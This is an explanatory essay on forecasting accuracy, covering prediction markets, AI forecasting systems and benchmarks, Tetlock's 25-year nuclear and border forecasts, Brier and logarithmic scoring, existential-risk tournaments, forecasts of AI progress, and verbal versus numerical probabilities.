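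Supporters of prediction markets have long argued that more bettors would make them more accurate. Asterisk (2026) treats this as established, though it adds that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport. Decker found that larger markets were not generally more accurate, but people may bet more on questions that are harder to forecast, which would hide an effect. To get around this problem, he studied money that reached markets by chance. Traders who win a bet on Polymarket put much of the money into other markets they already use. If a weather bettor and a basketball bettor take opposite sides of a coin-toss election, chance decides which of their usual markets receives the winner's money. In the short run, this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker thinks that larger markets may still help in the long run by giving people a reason to build better forecasting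 methods.

The price may not move because a small group of traders already sets it. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) describes research by Theis Ingerslev Jensen and colleagues, who found that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy. The majority's losses pay for it. Such a market resembles the Good Judgment Project more than an opinion poll, since both identify a few good forecasters and give them most of the weight.

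### How an AI forecaster works

Large language models can now do the same job as the tournament's volunteers. A typical AI forecaster is a program that has one or more of these models research a question and produce a probability. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute outlines the system of the company Cassi, which had the best results as of July 2026.

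1. A model breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
2. The program collects recent articles and data and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. Several models each write out their reasoning and give a probability.
4. Another model reads the reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The investment firm Bridgewater built a similar system, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. One model searches for news, choosing each search based on the results of the last. A supervising model then investigates disagreements between several forecasts of the same event. Finally, a formula corrects the systematic errors that language models tend to make. It multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both chosen to fit past results. This is the same arithmetic as extremizing, and it can shrink the log-odds as well as stretch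 them.

The system borrows several methods that worked for human forecasters. It starts from base rates, averages several estimates, and corrects the average using a record of past errors. It also costs little to rerun, so it can reconsider a question every day, which few volunteers do.

Ten runs of the same model on the same articles will make mostly the same errors, so averaging them helps little. Builders therefore often combine models from different companies. Alur and colleagues found that their system was less accurate than prices on heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the traders had not used.

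### Are AI systems as good as skilled people?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, conflict records and economic statistics, and the rest come from forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had statistically matched superforecasters. On the questions from forecasting platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time an AI system had done so. On the data questions, 17 AI entries ranked above that median in early results.

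According to the statistical test, if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time for Cassi and about 15% of the time for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. These gaps are therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and most of the superforecasters made them alone and hardly updated them. The Institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions, and it accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection that most of the superforecasters worked alone is sound, since the tournament's experiments showed that teams were more accurate than individuals. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for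 autumn 2026.

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which its ten professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions at the same time. In the latest season, the professionals' combined forecasts beat those of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December).

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals (points per question) |
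|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points come from the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 70% rather than 57%. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 70% and 69.8%.

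The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935), but the sample was also too small to show that the two teams were equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the data are consistent with the professionals leading 70% to 66%, or with the bots leading by as much.

A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals, but a team of only the ten best bots scored almost as well. In the individual rankings, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten. The ten bots therefore did better as a team than their individual rankings suggest, perhaps because averaging removed more noise from their forecasts than from the professionals'.

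AI systems have gone further in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system came third in the spring of 2026, behind two people. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup by 20 August. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who has worked with the company behind the third-placed system, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The Cup adds up points over many questions, which rewards answering all of them promptly, so tirelessness helps AI systems there much as it helped the superforecasters.

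By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. He puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. The Metaculus summer result is slightly less favourable to AI, but both put AI systems at about the level of a small group of the world's best forecasters, who had been clearly ahead only a year earlier.

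### Are they calibrated, or are they copying?

Researchers know less about the calibration of AI forecasters than about their overall accuracy, because the published rankings combine calibration with resolution. AI forecasters' raw probabilities seem to need correcting. When Metaculus applied the log-odds formula to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by a modest 0.016. An hour's training improved people's scores in a question's first week by only a little more.

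Some of the bots' worst errors come from near-certainty, as the volunteers' did. A bot may misread an open question as already resolved, or get the units of a number wrong, and then forecast 99%. Under logarithmic scoring, one such mistake can cancel a season's gains. Among the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those that kept their probabilities within fixed limits tended to score better. ForecastBench planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026, which would show whether AI systems also make their ranges too narrow.

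AI systems can also look skilled by copying market prices. The copied forecasts can be well calibrated, but they add no information to the prices. When the Forecasting Research Institute gave GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, the market prices for its questions, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the current leading systems do the same. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices.

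Good Judgment contrasts this with its own forecasters, who gave a 100% chance of an interest rate cut in September 2025 while the market's price was in the low 90s. They were right, but this is a poor example because moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it does not. When volunteers in the tournament said 100%, they were right 84% of the time. The superforecasters' record in 2023 is more impressive. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, market prices swung toward an end to interest rate rises, but the superforecasters hardly changed their probabilities, and the rises continued.

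### Conditional and unusual questions

Most questions in these contests are of familiar kinds, which makes the scoring fair but limits what the scores prove. Good Judgment points out that the questions ForecastBench takes from platforms include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Clients who pay for forecasts usually ask about events with few precedents and little data. In Good Judgment's work for clients, AI systems have not matched its superforecasters, though it says the sample is small.

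Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. For example, forecasters might estimate how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are the forecasts decision-makers need most, and also the hardest to score, because only one of the two conditions, victory or defeat, will come true.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose war is more likely in years when a government moves troops to its border. A good conditional forecast will give war a higher probability if the troops move, but part of the reason may be that governments move troops when they already expect a war. A minister who treats the difference between the probabilities of war with and without the troop movement as the effect of moving troops will be too sure of what her decision would do. A market price or an AI system's Brier score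 won't show this mistake, because both conditional forecasts can be perfectly calibrated.

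## Probability forecasts over decades

Training, selecting and combining forecasters work well on questions that close within months, but many decisions depend on events much further away. A government planning a missile defence system, for instance, wants to know which countries will have nuclear weapons in 25 years. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can make such forecasts with skill, and few studies have evidence because it takes so long to collect.

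### Skeptics and Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues contrast two camps, Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists, who disagree about how societies change. Skeptics hold that events too small for anyone to notice in time can change the course of history, and that nobody can then tell whether stabilising forces will bring it back or other forces will push it further away. If they are right, a forecaster's good long-range record is due to luck and will not last.

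Meliorists think societies are less sensitive to small events than this. Stabilising forces can keep some things steady for decades. Outside shocks may end these calm periods, but forecasters can partly foresee the shocks. Meliorists therefore expect long-range skill to depend on the subject, the period of history and the forecaster.

Skeptics and Meliorists disagree more about resolution than about calibration. A Skeptic can be well calibrated by forecasting the same base rate for every country that might build a nuclear bomb, as long as that rate stays roughly constant. Meliorists think some people can do better by telling the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

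### Why old forecasts are hard to score

The quickest way to test long-range forecasting would be to check forecasts made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy but learned little.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they did not define "reliable". Other forecasts were precise, but the data to check them were missing. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned could find figures only for other years.

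Some forecasts can be checked for accuracy but not for overconfidence. In 1972 forecasters expected the air to contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and it contained about 370. They gave no range or probability, so nobody can tell whether an error of that size fell outside what they thought likely. As far as Muehlhauser could find, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never scored the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

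Tetlock's project on political experts avoided most of these problems, but by 2005 only a few of its 10-year forecasts and none of its 25-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen toward chance, but by less than he had assumed from hearing the common claim that the project proves accuracy falls to chance five years ahead.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Fifteen of the 47 people counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

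The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The fourth column is the score from forecasting the base rate, calculated from the outcomes, on every question.

| Topic | Years ahead | Share that happened | Always giving that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
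| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts averaged 0.034 over all three horizons, and the non-experts averaged 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Forecasters' scores worsened on both topics as they looked further ahead, and 2.5 times as fast on borders. Some of this would have happened regardless of skill, because more countries change over 25 years than over five, and events with a 23% base rate are harder to forecast than events with a 2% one. Comparing the forecasters' scores with those from forecasting the base rate adjusts for this. On borders, the forecasters scored about a third better than the base rate at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth better at 25. The nuclear experts' score at 25 years was still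 about half the base rate's (lower is better).

In a later reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues measured how well people's forecasts distinguished events from non-events. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not, the chance that the experts had given the first the higher probability was 98% in five-year forecasts and 97% in 25-year forecasts. For the non-experts it fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

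The average 25-year forecasts show where the nuclear experts gained their lead.

| Country | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

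The political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists expected any capable country with dangerous neighbours to build nuclear weapons eventually. The experts also considered what holds countries back, such as sanctions and domestic politics.

Experts and non-experts were both fairly well calibrated. The calibration term of the Brier score was 0.002 or 0.003 for each group on each topic, so stated probabilities typically missed the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points. Forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation by 2 points at five years and 6 points at 25. They underestimated border change by about 3 points at both horizons, though the paper is inconsistent about whether chance could explain the 25-year gap. Bold forecasts were less reliable. When non-experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with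 23% for the experts.

Averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a formula designed to combine different pieces of information. This suggests that people disagreed about the distant future mostly because of random error rather than because they knew different things.

### What three countries can show

Tetlock and colleagues accept that the study is weak. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 points. They were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they attribute any predictability they found to "loading the methodological dice".

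The number of countries that went nuclear may matter more than any other figure in the study. Only three did so within the stated periods, though they produce ten cases in the data. Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of the ten, because they fell inside two of the periods that began in 1988 and all three that began in 1997. They also followed India's tests in the same year, so the two were hardly independent. The experts' lead therefore rests on foreseeing an arms race in South Asia and a North Korean bomb, and on not expecting many other countries to go nuclear.

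The experts' lead does not depend on Iran having stayed just short of a bomb. It grew slightly when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired one, and shrank from 0.03 to 0.02 when they assumed a wider arms race that included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

Skeptics can still call the nuclear result a fluke, and Meliorists can say that nobody yet understands border changes well enough to be an expert on them. Because each side can explain away almost any result, Tetlock and colleagues want both sides to bet in advance on how large the experts' advantage will be. They measure this advantage by dividing the average gap between the two groups' scores by how much the gap varies from question to question. A Skeptic might predict an advantage of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a Meliorist 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

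The experts' advantage on nuclear weapons was 0.4. If both predictions follow bell curves and the study measured the advantage exactly, that result is about 800 times as likely under the Meliorist's prediction as under the Skeptic's. If a study with so few events typically misses the true advantage by 0.2, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. The border questions, on which experts did slightly worse than non-experts, then favour the Skeptic by about 2 to 1. Together, the two results favour the Meliorist by less than 2 to 1.

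Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to longer horizons. On that curve, border forecasts became no better than a constant 50% shortly after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts were still better after 100. This is an easy test to pass, because a constant 50% is a poor forecast of rare events. At 25 years it would score 0.25 on the border questions, worse than the 0.17 for the base rate.

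### How risk adds up over time

A forecaster who gives an event the same small chance every year should give it a much larger chance over a century. If the chance in one period is f and the periods are independent, the chance that the event happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war therefore becomes a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4% chance over 100 years. Adding the annual probabilities instead would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

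The same formula gives the 10-year and 25-year forecasts that follow from a 5-year one.

| Chance over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% |

The forecasters in Tetlock's study raised their probabilities for longer horizons, by an average of 4 percentage points from 5 to 10 years and another 8 from 10 to 25. But most of those who began at 10% or more gave 25-year probabilities lower than their 5-year answers implied. The nuclear experts came closest to the implied figures. Tetlock and colleagues think that people started from their first number and adjusted it too little. A forecaster who does this will be too sure that nothing will change over longer periods, even if her 5-year forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

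Some of the shortfall may be sensible, because the formula assumes that the risk is the same in every period and that the forecaster knows what it is. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, which would give it a 20% chance of getting a bomb in each five-year period, and that without a programme the risk is zero. Her 5-year forecast should be 10%. The formula would then give 41% over 25 years, but her 25-year forecast should be about 34%, which is half of the 67% chance that a country with a programme would get a bomb in that time.

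In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The "implied" columns show the results of applying the formula to each group's average 10-year estimate.

| Years ahead | Nuclear experts | Implied | Non-experts | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
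| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages are close to consistent, while the non-experts' look much too low in the later years. Averaging explains part of the shortfall. If one person says 0% for ten years and another says 26%, their average is 13%. Their consistent answers for 100 years would be 0% and 95%, which average only 48%.

### Why calibration takes so long to check

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of ten independent events over the next 25 years, but the true chance of each is 15%, three times as high. The chance that none of the ten happens is 0.85^10 = 20%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 35%. So she has a 54% chance of seeing at most one event, which is what she would expect to see if her forecasts were calibrated.

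A longer list would expose her overconfidence more often. If she forecast fifty such events, six or more would happen 78% of the time, compared with 4% if her 5% forecasts were right. But fifty independent 25-year events are hard to find, since the collapse of one large state could determine the outcome of a dozen at once. She would probably have retired by the time the evidence arrived, too late for anyone who had relied on her forecasts.

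### Scoring forecasts of catastrophe

The nuclear experts gave lower chances of nuclear war than the non-experts did, and no nuclear war has happened, so the experts scored better. Their Brier scores on the 10- and 25-year questions averaged 0.01, against 0.06 for the non-experts. This is weak evidence of insight, because anyone who gave lower chances would also have scored better.

Tetlock and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The experts' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73, and their logarithmic scores would have been 3.21 and 2.63. The experts, who took the danger less seriously, would have gone from first place to last under both rules, by a wider margin under the logarithmic one. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the Brier score suits routine events but that forecasts of rare disasters should receive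 logarithmic scores.

The difference between the Brier score and the logarithmic rule is easiest to see for small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%. One forecaster says 0.01% and another says 1.99%, so each is wrong by 0.99 percentage points. Each error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic rule, the low forecast adds 0.036 to the expected penalty and the high one adds 0.003, so the penalty for underestimating is about twelve times as large.

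Both scoring rules are proper, so a forecaster with a definite probability in mind should report it under either. The logarithmic rule gives her a stronger reason to work out whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But if she cares more about avoiding a very bad score than about a good average, she may report probabilities higher than she believes. The penalty for underestimating a disaster also applies only if the disaster happens, and after human extinction nobody would be left to score the forecast.

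### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute studied forecasts of catastrophe without waiting for the outcomes. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

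The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who worried more about one threat also tended to worry more about the others, and those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk.

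The four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be surprising if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less surprising if people look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon show they were wrong. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

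The format may be partly to blame. In a comment on the announcement, one participant said that a single early forecast had taken about 90 minutes and that replies usually took more than a week. A second doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the remaining experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work to prevent such catastrophes, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. The gap between 6% and 1% may therefore reflect who joined as much as what experts in general believe.

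Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. The Institute had not run the same test on the experts or superforecasters. They are probably less easily swayed, but even a tenfold shift in their answers would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

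Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon. If the risk is the same every year, a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.08% a year, and a 1% chance is about 0.01%. The only result anyone could observe is survival, and ten years of it would hardly favour either view. The organisers therefore included many questions that would resolve within a few years, to see which group forecast more accurately.

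### How the first questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on four measures of AI progress.

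| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are bad misses, but all four concern AI over the same three years, so they provide little more evidence than one miss would. The Institute also chose them because they were striking, so they cannot show how well calibrated the forecasters were on all 38 questions.

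Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Assuming that technology moves faster than people expect would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

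Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than an educated sample of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's experts had also been less accurate than predictions of "more of the same", and these forecasters, who had much better credentials, had no more success against such predictions.

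### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared later forecasts with 18 months of results and found the same error. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 had also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This small error does not make them well calibrated, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid, just as someone who always dismisses nuclear war will look accurate as long as none occurs.

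Even recent forecasts have quickly fallen behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the institute's standing panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

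Some forecasters did better by expecting fast progress from the start. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers one-year forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who thought powerful AI was near. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and too high on a test of fixing software bugs.

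The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They expected three leading companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The details of a question can matter as much as the trend. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved one. According to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both said about 20%, while Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, said 40%. For 2027 he said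 only 2%, because the body that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all work have even less evidence behind them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. It describes surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of human work moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 medians are 69 years apart, although the two events sound almost the same.

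A forecaster should not expect her forecast to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she could move it now. One large shift can be a reasonable response to surprising news, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Repeated shifts in the same direction suggest that people are responding too little to each piece of news. In the 2026 panel survey, superforecasters and experts had both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer. The superforecasters had started lower and raised theirs more.

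The panel's ranges are wide, though nobody knows whether they are wide enough. Assuming that AI matches professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

### Does short-run accuracy predict long-run accuracy?

If skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting, a government could identify people who are good at 1-year questions and trust their forecasts for 2050. The tournament was partly a test of this idea, and the first results are discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their views on long-run risks, so the accuracy scores cannot help anyone choose between the 6% and 1% estimates of extinction risk.

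Nobody has long-run scores for these forecasters yet, so this does not show that short-run accuracy fails to predict long-run accuracy. Skilled forecasters may prove better on average at distant questions and still disagree about extinction. The 38 questions also contain too few independent surprises to rank forecasters reliably, and a noisy ranking will correlate only weakly with other measures.

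In the 25-year study, the nuclear experts were the most accurate group at both 5 and 25 years. But the questions overlap. For example, Pakistan's 1998 tests settled the 1997 questions for 5, 10 and 25 years together, so anyone who foresaw them did well on all three. A cleaner test would compare people's accuracy on events in the first five years with their accuracy on much later events.

Superforecasters earned their title on questions about politics and economics, yet they gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results in the table. A good record may be a less reliable guide when the subject changes, as well as when the horizon lengthens, and the important subjects are likely to change over 25 years.

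Meliorists reply that giving a forecaster's record no weight would mean being certain that none of the skill behind it carries over to forecasts decades ahead. That seems right, but it supports only a small adjustment. If forecasters with good records say 1% and other well-informed people say 6%, there is some reason to go below the midpoint but little reason to adopt 1%.

Researchers are looking for faster ways to test long-range forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing forecasters on simulated battlefields and markets, which researchers can run many times to estimate the true probability of each outcome. Skill at forecasting simulations might not carry over to the real world, because designers decide which surprises a simulation can contain. Alexander wants to know how AI forecasters' skill declines on unfamiliar kinds of questions. AI systems can answer thousands of questions,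 but researchers cannot easily test them on old 25-year questions, because the systems' training data usually includes the outcomes.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' logarithmic score on that question will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4.

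## What numerical probabilities add, and the case against them

Many of the most important forecasts will not be scored for decades, so the case for stating them as numbers must rest partly on other benefits. Critics argue that some futures cannot have probabilities, and that numbers can mislead the people who use them. Most of the evidence is about how people read forecasts and how accurate the forecasts are, with much less about whether numbers lead to better decisions.

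### Words that readers interpret differently

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. David Gray, the general who led their review, had meant odds of about 30 to 70. The invasion failed within three days. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites a history of the invasion reporting that in 1977 Gray still regretted not having insisted on numbers.

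*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews several decades of experiments on words such as "likely". Groups of readers roughly agree on what these words mean, and put "likely" at about 70%. But individuals differ more than most people realise, and have translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%. Only phrases for the middle and the ends of the scale, such as "about as likely as not" and "impossible", are clear.

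The meaning of a probability word also depends on the subject. One health authority recommended calling any medical risk above 1% "high", while students and doctors take "high risk" to mean 40–50%. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the news.

Several organisations have tried to solve the problem by defining the words.

| Word | European Food Safety Authority | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | NATO |
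|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% | 60–90% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% | 10–40% |

A 38% chance is "unlikely" on NATO's scale and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. Organisations rarely check whether readers understand their scales, and existing checks often show large gaps between the official meanings and readers' interpretations.

Words can also push readers towards a decision. In one experiment, people advised a migraine patient about a controversial new treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Among those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. The number steered people less, though the experiment cannot show which group gave the best advice.

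People generally prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. A forecaster can satisfy both preferences by writing "unlikely (about 25%)", as several of the researchers Teigen cites recommend.

### What rounding costs

Vague words do harm if forecasters can make finer distinctions than the words express. Friedman and colleagues tested whether they can, using 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. When they replaced the forecasters' numbers with the coarser values that common verbal categories allow, including the categories recommended for intelligence analysts, accuracy consistently fell. The difference between, say, 70% and 80% therefore carried information.

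Precise probabilities were more informative from some forecasters than from others. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little even when researchers rounded theirs to the nearest 20.

The size of the loss is easy to estimate, because an error adds its square to the expected Brier score. If the justified probabilities are spread evenly over a category of width w and the forecaster always reports the middle, the average addition is

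w² / 12

This is 0.009 with three equal categories, 0.002 with seven, and 0.0008 with 10-point steps. All three are smaller than the gain of about 0.02 from an hour's training.

For rare events, the loss of accuracy would be larger under the logarithmic score. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%, so it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred disaster from a one-in-a-million one.

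A forecaster may state a precise number without meaning it precisely. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) found clear evidence that American economists round their probabilities of a fall in output. A stated 30% may mean anything from 25% to 35%.

### Forecasting and political opinions

Taking part in forecasting tournaments also tends to reduce political polarisation, according to research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes that Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Harford's explanation is that good forecasts require an open mind. Someone who is sure that a tariff will ruin the economy has to consider how it might not before she can give a sensible probability that unemployment will pass 6%.

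This is encouraging, but people who volunteer for tournaments may be more willing than most to reconsider. The debates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed few minds. Moderate opinions are also not always more accurate than extreme ones.

### Decisions that need a number

Suppose a town can spend £10 million on a flood barrier that would prevent £200 million of damage if a great flood came. If it considers only the average cost, it should build the barrier when

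chance of flood × £200 million > £10 million

which means a chance above 5%. Being told that a flood is "unlikely" does not help, because the word covers chances on both sides of 5%. The number does not need to be very precise, however. The town should build at 20% and at 30%, so an argument between those two figures would be a waste of time.

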